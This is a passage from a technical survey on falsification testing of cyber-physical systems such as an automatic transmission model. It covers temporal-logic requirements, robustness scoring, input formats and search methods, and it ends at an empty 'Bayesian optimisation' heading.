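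Another tool, STL Debugger, explains what a formula means, partly through examples, so that users can compare this with what they intended and revise the formula. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), written by logicians, reports that even they benefited from the tool.

### Automatic translation

Requirements are easier to translate into temporal logic when they are already written in a form more exact than English. In *Falsification of Signal-Based Specifications for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lidén Eddeland (2019) worked with Volvo Cars on requirements that engineers had already expressed in terms of signals, and developed a method that converts them to temporal logic automatically.

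Researchers now use language models to translate requirements from English into temporal logic. The translation involves arithmetic as well as logic. For example, the requirement that an aircraft be above 10,000 feet and flying at 200 knots or more at some point within half an hour becomes, in metres and seconds, F[0,1800] ((altitude > 3048) ∧ (speed ≥ 102.89)).

Ye and colleagues tested several models on DeepSTL, a collection of synthetic English sentences with known formulas. Claude Opus 4.7 produced the reference formula 66% of the time, GPT-5.4 51%, and a much smaller model they had trained for the task 81%. More realistic requirements, with physical units and named signals, were harder. When people judged 100 English examples by meaning, Claude Opus 4.7 and a specially trained model were each right 53% of the time. On about 200 requirements that people had written without templates,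 the best score was 54%. The general-purpose models often invented operators, made conversion errors or confused signals, though newer models may do better.

Some translation errors come from vague or ambiguous English. "Within the next 30 seconds" does not make clear when the 30 seconds start, and "soon" gives no number. Fang and colleagues built a system that asks the user about such phrases before translating. On requirements with these problems, it got 91% to 98% right, depending on the type of problem, compared with 58% to 82% for general-purpose models that also asked questions. But the people answering the questions were researchers and graduate students with at least three years' experience of STL, and an engineer who needs the translation may give less helpful answers.

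A draft that is wrong about half the time can still save work if someone checks it carefully. People did badly at judging formulas by reading them, so it would be sensible to run the draft on a few traces whose correct verdict the engineer already knows.

### When nobody has written the requirement down

The 2013 program by Jin, Donzé and others, which fills in the blanks of a template, does requirement mining. *Active Requirement Mining of Bounded-Time Temporal Properties of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) defines the problem as finding values for the blanks such that every run of the system satisfies the formula. Very loose values meet this definition, such as an upper bound of 1,000 mph on a car's speed, but the useful values are tight ones.

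Suppose the template is G[0,20] (*v* < *x*) and the first simulation is the near miss that reached 119.6 mph. In steps of 0.1 mph, the smallest *x* for which this run satisfies the formula is 119.7. A falsifier then searches for a run that violates G[0,20] (*v* < 119.7) and finds one at full throttle, which takes the car to 120.2 mph. The program raises *x* to 120.3 and searches again. If it finds no violation, it returns 120.3.

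With two unknowns, there may be no single tightest answer. In G[0,*t*] (*v* < *x*), a shorter time allows a lower speed limit, so the engineer has to choose between pairs of time and speed. The mined limit also depends on a search that found no violation, so the car's true top speed may be higher. Mining describes the design as it is, including its faults. If a fault lets the car reach 120 mph when its designers intended 110, the mined limit will be about 120, and only someone who knows the intended figure will notice.

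## Scoring how close a run came to a violation

A falsification tool calculates the robustness of a run, the margin by which the run meets or breaks the requirement, by applying one rule for each operator in the requirement's formula.

### The rules

Donzé and Maler, in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, start by writing true as +1 and false as −1. "Not" then changes the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "always" takes the smallest value in its window. Robustness keeps these rules but replaces the +1 or −1 of each basic comparison with a margin. If ρ(φ, *t*) is the score of φ at time *t*, the rules are:

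- Comparison *f*(*s*) ≥ 0: the value of *f* at time *t*.
- ¬φ: −ρ(φ, *t*).
- φ₁ ∧ φ₂: the smaller of ρ(φ₁, *t*) and ρ(φ₂, *t*).
- G[*a*,*b*] φ: the lowest score of φ between *t* + *a* and *t* + *b*.
- F[*a*,*b*] φ: the highest score of φ in the same window.
- φ₁ U[*a*,*b*] φ₂: for each moment *t*′ in the window, take the smaller of ρ(φ₂, *t*′) and the lowest score of φ₁ from *t* to *t*′. The result is the highest of these values.

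It follows that "or" takes the larger of two scores, and that φ₁ → φ₂ scores the larger of −ρ(φ₁, *t*) and ρ(φ₂, *t*).

AT1, the speed limit, is G[0,20] (*v* < 120). The comparison *v* < 120 is short for ¬(*v* − 120 ≥ 0), so its score is −(*v* − 120), or 120 − *v*. The "always" operator, G, takes the lowest score in the first 20 seconds. This is +0.42 in the near miss that peaks at 119.6 mph and −0.21 in the full-throttle run.

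To see how "until" is scored, suppose the driver must keep the brake value below 50 until the car reaches 30 mph, which must happen within five seconds, and the trace has one sample per second. The car first exceeds 30 mph at four seconds, when it is doing 32 mph, a margin of 2. The brake has not gone above 40, a margin of 10, so the smaller margin is 2. At five seconds the car is doing 38 mph but the brake has risen to 45, so the margins are 8 and 5 and the smaller is 5. The score is the larger of the two results, 5.

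A tool evaluates the formula from the inside out. It first turns the speed trace into a trace of margins, then applies each operator to one or two traces of scores to produce another. Donzé and Maler join the samples with straight lines and compute the scores at the points where the slope changes. Their algorithm's running time grows linearly with the size of the formula, whereas an earlier tool's running time grew exponentially in some of their tests.

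### What the score guarantees

Fainekos and Pappas proved that, under these rules, the sign of a nonzero score always shows correctly whether the run met the requirement. A score of zero leaves the question open. For example, a car that peaks at exactly 120 mph violates *v* < 120 and satisfies *v* ≤ 120, but scores zero on both.

Second, any trace that stays closer to the simulated one than the size of the score, at every moment, has the same verdict. Every speed trace within 0.42 mph of the near miss therefore satisfies AT1. An engineer who knows roughly how accurate the model is can compare its error with the score. If the model's speeds could be wrong by 1 mph, neither the near miss nor the counterexample shows whether the real car would satisfy AT1 with the same pedal inputs.

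The true distance to a violation may be larger than the score. Fainekos and Pappas give the example of a signal that must always lie either between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. Together the two ranges cover everything between −2 and 2, so a signal that stays at 0 is 2 away from a violation. But 0 is only 1 away from the nearest edge of each range, and the score for "or" is the larger of the two distances, so the signal scores 1. For a satisfied formula that contains only comparisons, "and" and "always", the score equals the true distance, so the near miss is 0.42 mph from breaking AT1.

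All these distances are between traces, not between inputs. The near miss and the counterexample differ by only 0.63 in score, although one driver has released the throttle completely by 25 seconds and the other never does. A run with a tiny positive score may need a large change to the pedals before it violates the requirement, or it may already be as close to a violation as the system can get.

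### The moment that fixes the score

Because the rules only select a minimum or a maximum, the final score comes from one comparison at one moment. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues call this moment the critical time and find it with a second set of rules, which retrace those selections. For "and", the critical time is that of the part with the lower score. For "always", their program finds the moment in the window when the inner formula scores lowest, then takes the inner formula's critical time at that moment. "Eventually" works the same way but uses the highest score, and "not" leaves the critical time unchanged. If several moments tie, the program takes the earliest.

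For both AT1 runs the critical time is 20 seconds, when the car is fastest within the window. In a nested formula, the critical time can differ from the time at which the inner formula scores lowest. For example, G[0,10] F[1,3] (*x* ≥ 0) requires that, for every moment in the first ten seconds, the signal be non-negative at some point one to three seconds later. In the example that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues plot, the inner formula scores lowest at two seconds, so the relevant window runs from three to five seconds. The signal peaks in that window at three seconds, where it is 0.6, so the critical time is three seconds. Lowering the signal slightly there reduces the score to 0.54.

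An engineer can use the critical time to decide which part of a run to inspect, and some falsifiers that use language models include it in their prompts.

### Margins in time

Robustness measures how far a signal could move up or down before the verdict changes, but a run can also be close to failing because something happens almost too early or too late. Donzé and Maler compare three signals under the requirement that *x* must be positive at some point in a window. One is positive for most of the window, another has a brief spike, and the third becomes positive just before the window ends. All three reach the same peak, so they have the same robustness, although a small delay would make the third fail.

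They therefore define time robustness. If a comparison is true at time *t*, its score is how long it stays true after *t*, and if it is false, its score is minus how long it stays false. A second version measures backwards from *t*. The other rules stay the same. If the forward version gives *s* seconds, moving the threshold crossings earlier by less than *s* does not change the verdict. The near miss has a small time margin too, because the car passes 120 mph shortly after the 20-second window closes.

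Time robustness jumps whenever a comparison changes from true to false, and Donzé and Maler regard these jumps as unavoidable. They also combine time robustness with robustness in value, by fixing a margin in value and computing the time robustness at that margin. Schön and Lindemann (2026) develop another combined measure, for discrete-time signals, in *Spatiotemporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Tasks using Multi-Objective Reasoning*.

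### Where the score misleads a search

The sign of the ordinary score is reliable, but a falling score does not always mean that the search is getting closer to a violation. One reason is that signals come in different units. AT6a requires that if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 seconds, the car must stay below 35 mph for the first four. By the rule for implication, its score is the larger of two numbers:

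- the highest engine speed in 30 seconds, minus 3,000
- 35 minus the highest car speed in the first four seconds

Suppose the engine peaks at 3,400 rpm and the car reaches 30 mph in time. The score is max(400, 5) = 400. If the next run reaches 34 mph with the same engine peak, the score is still 400, so the search cannot detect the progress on car speed, which is known as the scale problem.

It can also lead the search to the wrong run. A gentle drive that peaks at 2,500 rpm and 15 mph scores max(−500, 20) = 20. A run that peaks at 3,050 rpm and 36 mph scores max(50, −1) = 50, which ranks it further from a violation, although a slightly lower engine speed would make it a counterexample. The difficulty comes partly from the requirement itself, because a driver can violate AT6a only by accelerating quickly while keeping the engine slow, and these aims conflict. Sato, Waga and Hasuo (2020) argue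 that the usual robustness rules are poorly suited to finding such delicate trade-offs.

Another problem is that the score can be flat over large regions. AT51 requires the gearbox to stay in first gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. A run that stays in first gear for 2.6 seconds is much closer to a violation than one that stays for 20, but the formula gives them the same score because both are in first gear throughout the 2.5-second window. The gear is a whole number, so it has no margin that shrinks as a shift approaches.

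Lidén Eddeland, Miremadi and Åkesson (2020), in *Evaluating Optimization Solvers and Robust Semantics for Simulation-Based Falsification*, found evidence of such plateaus. They tested the four gear requirements with CMA-ES, an evolutionary search, once with ordinary robustness and once with a score that showed only pass or fail. On each requirement, both scores gave the same success rate and the same average number of simulations. ATheNA's developers seem to have reached a similar view. According to Khandait and colleagues, they gave robustness a weight of zero for AT51 and relied on a hand-written score that pulls the first three throttle settings towards 35%, 0% and 50%. They had to reverse-engineer the model to write this score.

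Finally, the score depends only on the worst moment. A car that touches 119 mph once and a car that stays at 119 mph for ten seconds both score 1 on AT1, though a small disturbance could cause a violation at many more moments in the second case.

### Remedies for the scale problem

The simplest remedy is to normalise the signals, for example by dividing each margin by its limit. In the first AT6a run, 400/3,000 is about 0.13 and 5/35 is about 0.14, so the score now comes from the car speed. If the car gets faster, the score comes from the engine speed instead, so the search has to work on both. Dividing by positive numbers never changes the score's sign. But someone has to choose the divisors, and a poor choice brings the problem back. Even with good divisors, the score at any moment reflects only one of the two signals.

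ForeSee, one of the tools in the ARCH-COMP competition, avoids the comparison by using a score called QB-robustness, which combines quantitative and Boolean evaluation. It computes a margin for one chosen part of the formula and checks only whether the rest is true or false. For AT6a, it could measure the margin on car speed and check only whether the engine stayed below 3,000 rpm, so it would never compare 400 with 5. However, the search then gets no gradual guidance on the unmeasured part. Measuring some parts also works better than measuring others, so ForeSee uses a tree search to choose.

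ForeSee's developers reported better results than falsifiers guided by ordinary robustness, but in the 2026 competition ForeSee had no clear advantage over random sampling on the requirements that combine engine speed with car speed. On AT6a and its two variants, which have longer time windows and higher speed limits, ForeSee needed 108, 252 and 149 simulations on average, while random sampling needed 74, 251 and 185. On AT1, ForeSee succeeded in eight runs out of ten and random sampling in none, but AT1 involves only one signal, so the scale problem cannot explain that difference.

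### Scores that use more of the run

Additive scoring comes from work on valued Booleans, which Claessen, Smallbone and others introduced in 2018. A valued Boolean is a pair, a truth value and a non-negative number for its strength. Keeping the truth value separate removes the ambiguity at zero, but Lidén Eddeland and colleagues consider the pair equivalent in practice to an ordinary signed score. The additive rule for "and" is more important:

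- If both scores *a* and *b* are positive, the result is 1/(1/*a* + 1/*b*).
- If both are negative, the result is *a* + *b*.
- Otherwise, the result is the smaller of the two.

With margins of 5 and 20, ordinary robustness is 5 and the additive score is 4. If the second margin shrinks to 10, ordinary robustness stays at 5 but the additive score drops to 3.3. "Or" adds positive scores, so the first AT6a run scores 405, and raising the car speed from 30 to 34 mph lowers the score to 401. The search can now detect this progress, though other changes in the score can easily hide a drop of 4 in 405.

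"Always" applies the "and" rule to every sample in its window, so the additive score also depends on how long a near miss lasts. The score's sign is still correct, but its size is no longer a safe distance, because a sum can exceed the true margin. The score also depends on the sampling rate. A car that stays 10 mph below its limit for 2,000 samples scores 0.005, and sampling twice as often halves the score.

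Averaging the margins over time is riskier. Lindemann and Dimarogonas (2016), in *Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Discrete Average Space Robustness*, replace the minimum in "always" with a mean, which makes the calculations for their controller much easier. A positive average does not guarantee that the formula holds, as they point out, so they add constraints to the controller. A falsifier that relied on the average alone would miss the full-throttle counterexample to AT1. The car takes more than eight seconds to pass 82 mph, so its average margin over the 20 seconds is at least 15 mph, even though it ends up over the limit.

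Smooth scores address a different difficulty. Minimum and maximum have sharp corners, where the source of the score switches from one signal or moment to another, and optimisers that follow slopes work better without them. Chen, Vargas de Mendonça and colleagues, in *A General Framework for Robust Quantitative Semantics of Signal Temporal Logic*, describe a common substitute for the maximum:

max_β(*x*, *y*) = (1/β) ln(e^(β*x*) + e^(β*y*))

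A larger β makes the smooth maximum more accurate but less smooth. The result is always slightly above the true maximum, so it can have the wrong sign near zero. With β = 10, an "or" whose two parts both score −0.05 gets about +0.02, so a real violation looks like a pass. The matching smooth minimum is slightly too low and can make a pass look like a violation, though a tool can catch this by checking the run again with the exact rules. A gradient-based optimiser also needs to know how the trace changes with the input, which a black-box simulator does not provide.

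On five test problems, Chen and colleagues tried a smooth score that also sums over time, and the search found no violations. The score changed during the search but stayed positive, possibly because some real violations had positive scores. They also found a mistake in the published proof that this score always has the correct sign. A correct sign is not enough for the search to succeed, though. Another score they tried, which used the minimum for every operator, always had the correct sign when it was not zero, but it stayed at zero throughout and the search again found no violations.

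### How much the choice of score matters

Lidén Eddeland and colleagues compared ordinary, additive and true/false scoring on 19 competition requirements. They used four search algorithms and ran each combination 50 times, with at most 300 simulations per run. The table shows the share of runs that found a violation for some of the more informative cases. CC5 is a requirement on the gaps between cars in a line of five. SNOBFIT is a search algorithm that also spreads its samples over the input space.

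| Requirement | Search | Ordinary | Additive | True/false | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1, speed limit | Simulated annealing | 52% | 72% | 0% | 0% |
| AT1, speed limit | CMA-ES | 100% | 100% | 6% | 0% |
| AT51, first gear | CMA-ES | 36% | 64% | 36% | 100% |
| AT54, fourth gear | CMA-ES | 38% | 76% | 38% | 98% |
| AT54, fourth gear | Simulated annealing | 88% | 58% | 88% | 98% |
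| CC5, gaps between cars | SNOBFIT | 10% | 28% | 54% | 36% |

True/false scoring was the worst overall with all four algorithms and nearly useless on AT1, which is the clearest evidence that robustness helps. Robustness doesn't help when the score is flat, as it is for the gear requirements. CMA-ES handles flat scores badly and did worse than random sampling there. Additive scoring made some of its runs succeed, probably because it reflects both the worst moment and how many moments satisfy a comparison. With simulated annealing, though, additive scoring made the results on AT54 worse. On CC5, SNOBFIT did best without any margin, so the margins there apparently led the search away from the violations.

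Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern with Nelder–Mead, one of the four search algorithms that Lidén Eddeland and colleagues had used. On their five problems, the search found a violation after 65, 43, 26, 55 and 352 simulations with ordinary robustness, and after 205, 63, 127, 178 and 560 with true/false scoring. Additive scoring needed the same number of simulations as ordinary robustness on four of the five. They also repeated part of the earlier comparison with ten runs per requirement. On AT1, the search found a violation in eight runs with ordinary robustness, five with additive scoring and none with true/false scoring. It found one in nine runs with a new score that keeps the minimum for "and" but adds up positive scores for "or", too small a difference from eight to mean much. Since no score was best everywhere, Chen and colleagues advise engineers to try several on their own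 system.

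## Choosing the inputs and the simulator

The tester must decide what the search may change before a score is useful. Control points describe a signal with a few numbers instead of infinitely many, but they limit the search to signals those numbers can produce.

### From ten numbers to two signals

Each candidate for the transmission consists of ten numbers, in an input format that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues adopted from Ψ-TaLiRo, the Python version of S-TaLiRo. Seven are throttle values from 0 to 100, spaced 8.3 seconds apart. The other three are brake values from 0 to 325, at 0, 25 and 50 seconds.

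The tester also needs a rule for the values between the points. Ramezani (2022), in *On Optimization-Based Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describes the usual ones:

- Constant: the signal keeps its value until the next point, then jumps.
- Linear: a straight line joins neighbouring points.
- Cubic: a smooth curve joins them. The common version, pchip, does not overshoot the points.

The interpolation rule can determine whether a candidate is a counterexample. The near miss on the 120 mph limit used cubic interpolation with the inputs (100, 100, 100, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). Its third throttle point is at 16.7 seconds and its fourth at 25, so the throttle has closed to about 65% when the 20-second window ends. With linear interpolation it would be at 60%. With constant interpolation it would stay fully open until 25 seconds. The first 20 seconds would then be identical to the full-throttle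 run that reaches 120.2 mph, so the same ten numbers would violate the requirement.

The spacing of the points also matters. The last two throttle points, at about 42 and 50 seconds, cannot affect the first 20 seconds, so a search on the speed limit varies two numbers unnecessarily. With linear interpolation, the throttle also needs 8.3 seconds to go from closed to fully open, whereas a real driver can open it in well under a second. Aerts, Tong Minh and colleagues point out in *Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* that fixed spacing limits the frequencies an input can contain, so the search may miss those to which the system is sensitive.

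Some problems have no time-varying inputs. In the competition's F-16 benchmark, for example, the search chooses only the aircraft's initial roll, pitch and yaw.

### The format can matter more than the search

In the free format of the ARCH-COMP competition, each team chooses its own input signals, as long as the choice is reasonable and doesn't rely on knowing the solution. In the fixed format, every team uses piecewise-constant signals, which for the transmission may jump at most every five seconds. The table shows Khandait and colleagues' results for the requirements that a gear, once engaged, stay engaged for 2.5 seconds. ConBO-LS, a search in Ψ-TaLiRo, picks each new input using a statistical model of earlier scores. It used cubic interpolation in the free format. Each cell gives the number of successful runs out of ten and, in brackets, the average number of simulations those runs needed.

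| Requirement | Random, free | Random, fixed | ConBO-LS, free | ConBO-LS, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT51, first gear | 1 (923) | 10 (20.5) | 0 | 10 (10.1) |
| AT52, second gear | 10 (4.1) | 10 (74.1) | 10 (6.3) | 10 (67.8) |
| AT53, third gear | 10 (18.6) | 10 (1.5) | 10 (19.7) | 10 (4.1) |
| AT54, fourth gear | 3 (932) | 10 (47.9) | 6 (1,008) | 10 (37.4) |

Changing the format made far more difference here than replacing random sampling with a sophisticated search. On AT51, random sampling found a violation about once in 14,400 simulations with the free format and about once in 20 with the fixed format.

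The likely reason is that the fixed format has jumps. The gearbox's speed threshold depends on the throttle, so a sudden change in throttle can immediately move the threshold past the current speed. If the car has just shifted into fourth and the driver suddenly floors the pedal, the gearbox drops back to third, which violates AT54. A throttle that takes several seconds to open rarely produces such a quick reversal.

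Smooth inputs are enough to violate AT52. In the run that MathWorks describes, the car enters second gear at about two seconds and leaves it at about four, which is already too soon. This doesn't explain why random sampling needs 18 times as many simulations with jumps.

The two falsifiers based on language models show the same pattern. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues' falsifier, which uses smooth inputs, never falsified AT51 or AT54, while GLLMPro, which uses piecewise-constant inputs, falsified both in all ten runs. The input format may not explain the whole difference, because the first falsifier was limited to 100 simulations per run and GLLMPro needed 161 on average for AT54. Changing the format also does not always help, since random sampling failed to violate the 120 mph limit with either one.

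### Pulses, steps and curves

*On Input Generators for Cyber-Physical Systems Falsification* (Ramezani, Donzé and colleagues, 2024) compared formats more systematically. It tested 44 requirements with four search methods, ranging from a simple mix of extreme and random values to two Bayesian optimisers. Each combination was run five times, with at most 1,000 simulations per run.

With three numbers per input signal, a piecewise-constant input has two levels and a switching time. Such inputs violated 40 to 43 of the requirements at least once, depending on the search, compared with 32 to 37 for linear interpolation and 32 to 36 for cubic interpolation. With five numbers per signal the gap almost disappeared, so the interpolation rule seems to matter most when few numbers describe each signal.

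They also tried pulses, which are square waves described by a period, a width, a delay, a low level and a high level. These five numbers are enough to produce a constant signal, a single step or rapid switching. When only the pulse width varied, every search broke 33 of the 44 requirements in every run, partly because many of the benchmarks fail under very simple inputs.

The idea of using pulses as inputs came from a steam condenser with a neural-network controller. An earlier counterexample for this system, found with methods from optimal control, switched back and forth between the two ends of the permitted range. *Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems using Input Pulse Generators* (2021) therefore introduced pulses, and every search tried broke the requirement by varying only the period. No tool that tried this problem in the 2026 competition solved it, though FReaK had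 done so in 2025.

An input format that covers the space of signals well is not necessarily good at finding violations. Sine waves gave the best coverage, both of values over time and of frequencies, but usually exposed violations of fewer requirements than step signals did. Ramezani and colleagues suggest that violations tend to cluster, so covering the space evenly may use most of the simulations outside those clusters.

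### Few numbers or many

A family of inputs described by too few numbers may contain no counterexample, but with too many numbers the search may never find the counterexamples that exist. Suppose a violation needs the throttle within 5% of fully open at four control points. Random sampling will satisfy that once in 160,000 candidates on average, compared with once in 20 if a single number sets the throttle for the whole run.

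Extra control points can make a search less effective even when they have no effect on the system. Aerts and colleagues gave the transmission a second input that was connected to nothing and had 210 control points, for a total of 217. S-TaLiRo's search proposed each new candidate by moving in a random direction until any control point reached the end of its range. With 217 control points, one is nearly always close to its limit, so the steps were tiny. This search found a violation of the easiest of four requirements in 51% of runs, compared with 99% for a version that moved the two inputs independently.

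Testers can also search over the number of control points. Aerts and colleagues let it vary from 7 to 210, using an outer search to choose the number and an inner search to choose the values. One requirement was that the car never reach 120 km/h and then 125 km/h within ten seconds. The outer search led to a violation in every run, compared with 28% of runs when the number was chosen at random, because only a small range of numbers worked. But each run could use up to 40,000 simulations, far more than is practical for most testers.

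*Fast Falsification of Hybrid Systems using Probabilistically Adaptive Input* (Ernst, Zhang and Sedwards, 2018) starts with coarse inputs and refines them only where necessary. Its algorithm builds an input one segment at a time. At first it mostly tries extreme values, such as a throttle of 0 or 100, then the midpoint, then the quarter points, and then finer values. It can also start with long segments and move to shorter ones. As it runs out of coarse choices, finer ones become more likely, and it often returns to the beginnings of inputs that have scored well.

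On AFC27, the fuel-control requirement about sudden throttle changes, this method succeeded in all 50 runs after 3.9 simulations on average. CMA-ES, an evolutionary search, succeeded in 41 runs and needed 121. A throttle that moves between its extremes makes the sudden changes that trigger AFC27. The advantage did not come from refining the timing, because the segment length was fixed throughout this test. CMA-ES was faster on one transmission requirement, where it needed 13 simulations and this method needed 33.

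### Keeping inputs realistic

An unconstrained search will find inputs that no driver or road would produce, such as both pedals pressed fully at once. An engineer may reasonably ignore a violation that depends on such inputs.

The simplest constraint is a range for each number. The range has to be chosen carefully, because a search can miss violations that still exist within a narrow one. Aerts and colleagues tested a circuit that converts analogue signals to digital ones. S-TaLiRo's original search found violations in 67% of runs with the input limited to ±0.45, in 11% at ±0.35 and in 2% at ±0.30. The improved search still found violations in 86% of runs at ±0.30, so the original search was missing violations that existed.

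Timing constraints are also common. In the competition's free format, the target position for the levitating magnet may jump at most once every three seconds. In the fuel controller benchmark, the engine speed must stay constant during a run. Control points can enforce both rules without any need to check the inputs.

Constraints that link several inputs take more thought:

- Choose numbers that cannot break the rule. One pedal value from −1 to 1, with negative values for the brake and positive ones for the throttle, makes it impossible to press both pedals.
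- Discard invalid candidates before simulating them. GLLMPro does this with the language model's proposals. It costs little unless valid candidates are rare.
- Put the assumption in the formula, as in "if the driver never presses both pedals, the car stays below 120 mph". The tool then treats an invalid run as a pass, but the score has to compare pedal positions with speeds, which brings back the scale problem.
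- Generate inputs from a timed automaton, a state machine with clocks. It could require, for example, five to ten seconds of acceleration followed by two to four seconds of braking. Ramezani and colleagues note that this is more general than a pulse but takes much more work to set up.

### Choosing the simulator

The same input can drive several versions of a system as its development proceeds. Engineers distinguish them by how much of the real controller they contain:

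- Model-in-the-loop: the controller and the plant are both models, usually in a tool such as Simulink. This is where most published falsification takes place.
- Software-in-the-loop: the compiled controller code runs on an ordinary computer against a model of the plant. Tests can now reveal coding errors, such as a number that overflows.
- Hardware-in-the-loop: the code runs on the real control unit, connected to a computer that simulates the plant and its sensor signals. Tests can also reveal problems with timing and electrical interfaces.

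Later stages include more of the real system but make searching harder. A hardware rig has to run in real time, so 1,500 runs of 50 seconds take almost 21 hours, not counting resets. Small timing differences can also change an input's score slightly from run to run. A sensible approach is therefore to search on the model first and replay the most dangerous inputs on the hardware.

Models can be slow too. Khandait and colleagues mention some that take hours per simulation. At two hours each, 1,500 simulations would take 125 days. ARIsTEO was built for such models and does most of its searching on an approximation that runs faster.

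Running simulations in parallel also helps. Ramezani points out that tests of pure software models can use thousands of computers at once, whereas every extra hardware rig needs its own control unit. Random sampling benefits most, because a search that learns from earlier scores has to wait for them.

A tool can also save time by stopping a run once the verdict is certain. For the 120 mph limit, nothing after 20 seconds matters. Ernst and colleagues found that pausing and resuming Simulink added too much overhead, so their tool simulates each candidate from the beginning instead of reusing the start of an earlier run.

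All this assumes that the simulator is a good enough guide to the real system, which needs separate checks.

### Describing road scenes

In tests of automated driving, the inputs mostly describe the car's surroundings: the road, the weather, and the positions and movements of other vehicles. A list of ranges describes these poorly, because if the search chose each car's coordinates independently, most scenes would have cars off the road or overlapping.

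Scenario description languages let the tester state how the objects relate. One of the best known is Scenic, which Daniel Fremont and colleagues published in 2019. A Scenic program describes a set of scenes, such as those in which a car is parked half a metre from the kerb, at an angle of 10 to 20 degrees to the road. Scenic calculates the coordinates from a map and uses defaults for whatever the tester leaves open, such as placing a car on the road and facing it in the direction of traffic. The tester can add conditions that every scene must meet, and Scenic discards scenes that break them. Later versions can also describe how cars and pedestrians behave over time.

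On its own, Scenic generates scenes at random, using the probabilities in the program. VerifAI, a toolkit from the same research group, can instead choose some of the values, such as the parked car's angle, with a search guided by the scores of earlier simulations. The search works as it did for the transmission, except that the Scenic program turns the chosen numbers into a street scene instead of a pedal signal.

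The tester still has to think of what the program should include. If the program doesn't include a cyclist, no search will find a scene in which the car fails to brake for one.

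## Searching with numerical optimisers

Once the tester has a score and an input format, falsification becomes a minimisation problem. For the transmission, the tester looks for ten numbers that make the score negative. Many minimisers follow a function's slope downhill, but a black-box simulator does not supply a slope. The tester could estimate it by changing each of the ten numbers slightly, which takes ten extra simulations per step. The estimate would often be misleading, though, because the score has sharp corners and can also jump, for example where a little more throttle causes an extra gear shift.

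Corso and colleagues point out that the score also tends to have many local minima, which are inputs that score lower than all their neighbours without violating the requirement. In other places the score is flat. Ramezani simulated a car with adaptive cruise control under 400 combinations of the acceleration of the car in front during the first 7.5 seconds and its acceleration afterwards. When the car in front sped up strongly and then braked only gently, the safety margin was smallest at the start, before either acceleration had any effect, so all these combinations had the same score.

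Falsification tools mostly use derivative-free methods, which need only the scores of the inputs they have tried.

### Random sampling as the baseline

Uniform random sampling ignores even the scores. Its chance of success depends only on the falsifying volume *p*, the share of the permitted input space that violates the requirement. The chance of at least one violation in *N* simulations is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

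With 1,500 simulations on randomly chosen inputs, the chance of finding at least one violation is 78% if one input in 1,000 violates the requirement, but only 1.5% if one in 100,000 does. A more elaborate search is worth using only if it has a better chance of finding a violation in the same number of simulations.

Ramezani recommends a slightly stronger baseline that mixes random inputs with corners, which are inputs where every number is at one end of its range. The transmission's ten numbers have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 corners. A driver breaks the 120 mph limit if the first four throttle values are 100 and the first two brake values are 0, whatever the other four numbers are, so at least 16 corners are counterexamples. Trying corners in random order would find one after about 60 simulations on average, whereas ten runs of uniform sampling found none in 15,000 simulations. But trying corners won't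 find a violation that requires a half-open throttle, and the number of corners doubles with every added control point.

### Random walks and simulated annealing

At each step, Abbas and colleagues' random walk tries a new input near the current one. It always moves there if the score is lower or the same. If the score is higher, it moves with probability

exp(−β × (new score − current score))

Suppose the current run peaks at 115 mph, so it scores 5, and the new one peaks at 113 mph and scores 7. With β = 0.5, the walk accepts the worse input with probability e⁻¹, or about 37%. With β = 2, the probability is e⁻⁴, or about 2%. Accepting worse inputs lets the walk escape a local minimum. Simulated annealing traditionally starts with a small β to explore, then raises it gradually so that the walk settles into a minimum.

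The main setting is therefore β, and the right value depends on the units of the score. If the margin is in revolutions per minute, β = 0.5 makes the walk reject practically every input that is worse by 100 rpm. Abbas and colleagues adjust β during the search so that the walk accepts about as many inputs as it rejects.

They compared their walk with uniform sampling on the transmission and on an analogue-to-digital circuit. Each method had 100 runs of up to 1,000 simulations. The table shows how many runs found a violation.

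| Problem | Random walk | Uniform sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission, speed below 120 km/h or engine below 4,500 rpm | 97 | 100 |
| Transmission, a harder requirement | 51 | 0 |
| Circuit, input within ±0.45 | 84 | 81 |
| Circuit, input within ±0.40 | 58 | 40 |
| Circuit, input within ±0.35 | 21 | 1 |

The walk's advantage grew as violations became rarer. On the easy transmission requirement it did slightly worse than uniform sampling, apparently because a few runs got trapped in local minima. For two other transmission requirements, neither method found a violation, but the walk reached lower scores, averaging 0.41 on one of them compared with 0.57 for uniform sampling.

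A long enough walk provably favours low-scoring inputs, but this usually takes far too many steps for the theorem to be of much practical help.

If every nearby input has the same score, the walk accepts them all and wanders at random. For requirements about discrete modes, Abbas and colleagues make the score vary in some of these flat regions by counting how many mode changes separate the system from the forbidden mode. With this score, the walk found a violation of one such transmission requirement in 94 of 100 runs, compared with 55 for uniform sampling. The tester must know which modes can follow which, so the system is no longer a complete black box.

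### CMA-ES and Nelder–Mead

CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, moves a whole population of inputs. It draws them from a normal distribution, which forms a cloud around a central point, and then repeats these steps:

1. Simulate every input in the population, typically about ten when there are ten numbers to choose.
2. Rank the inputs by score and move the centre towards the best ones.
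3. Stretch the cloud in directions that have led to lower scores, and widen or narrow it depending on recent progress.
4. Draw a new population from the adjusted cloud.

If the best inputs have more throttle at both the first and second control points, for example, CMA-ES stretches its cloud of sampled inputs so that later ones tend to raise both together. A search that changed one number at a time could miss that combination. CMA-ES uses only the ranking of the scores, so multiplying every score by 100 does not affect it, whereas a random walk with a fixed β would behave quite differently.

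The tester chooses the population size, the starting point and the cloud's initial width. A narrow cloud may converge on the nearest local minimum, while a wide one takes longer to converge. Where the score is flat, the ranking is arbitrary, so the cloud can drift or shrink at random. This probably explains why the method did worse than random sampling on the gear requirements.

Nelder–Mead is simpler and keeps one more point than there are numbers to choose, so 11 for the transmission. It usually replaces the worst point with its reflection through the centre of the others, moving it further if that works well and less far if it does not. If this also fails, it moves all the points towards the best one. It needs few simulations per step but easily ends up in a local minimum, so the Breach tool runs it from many starting points, including corners of the search space.

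### Bayesian optimisation

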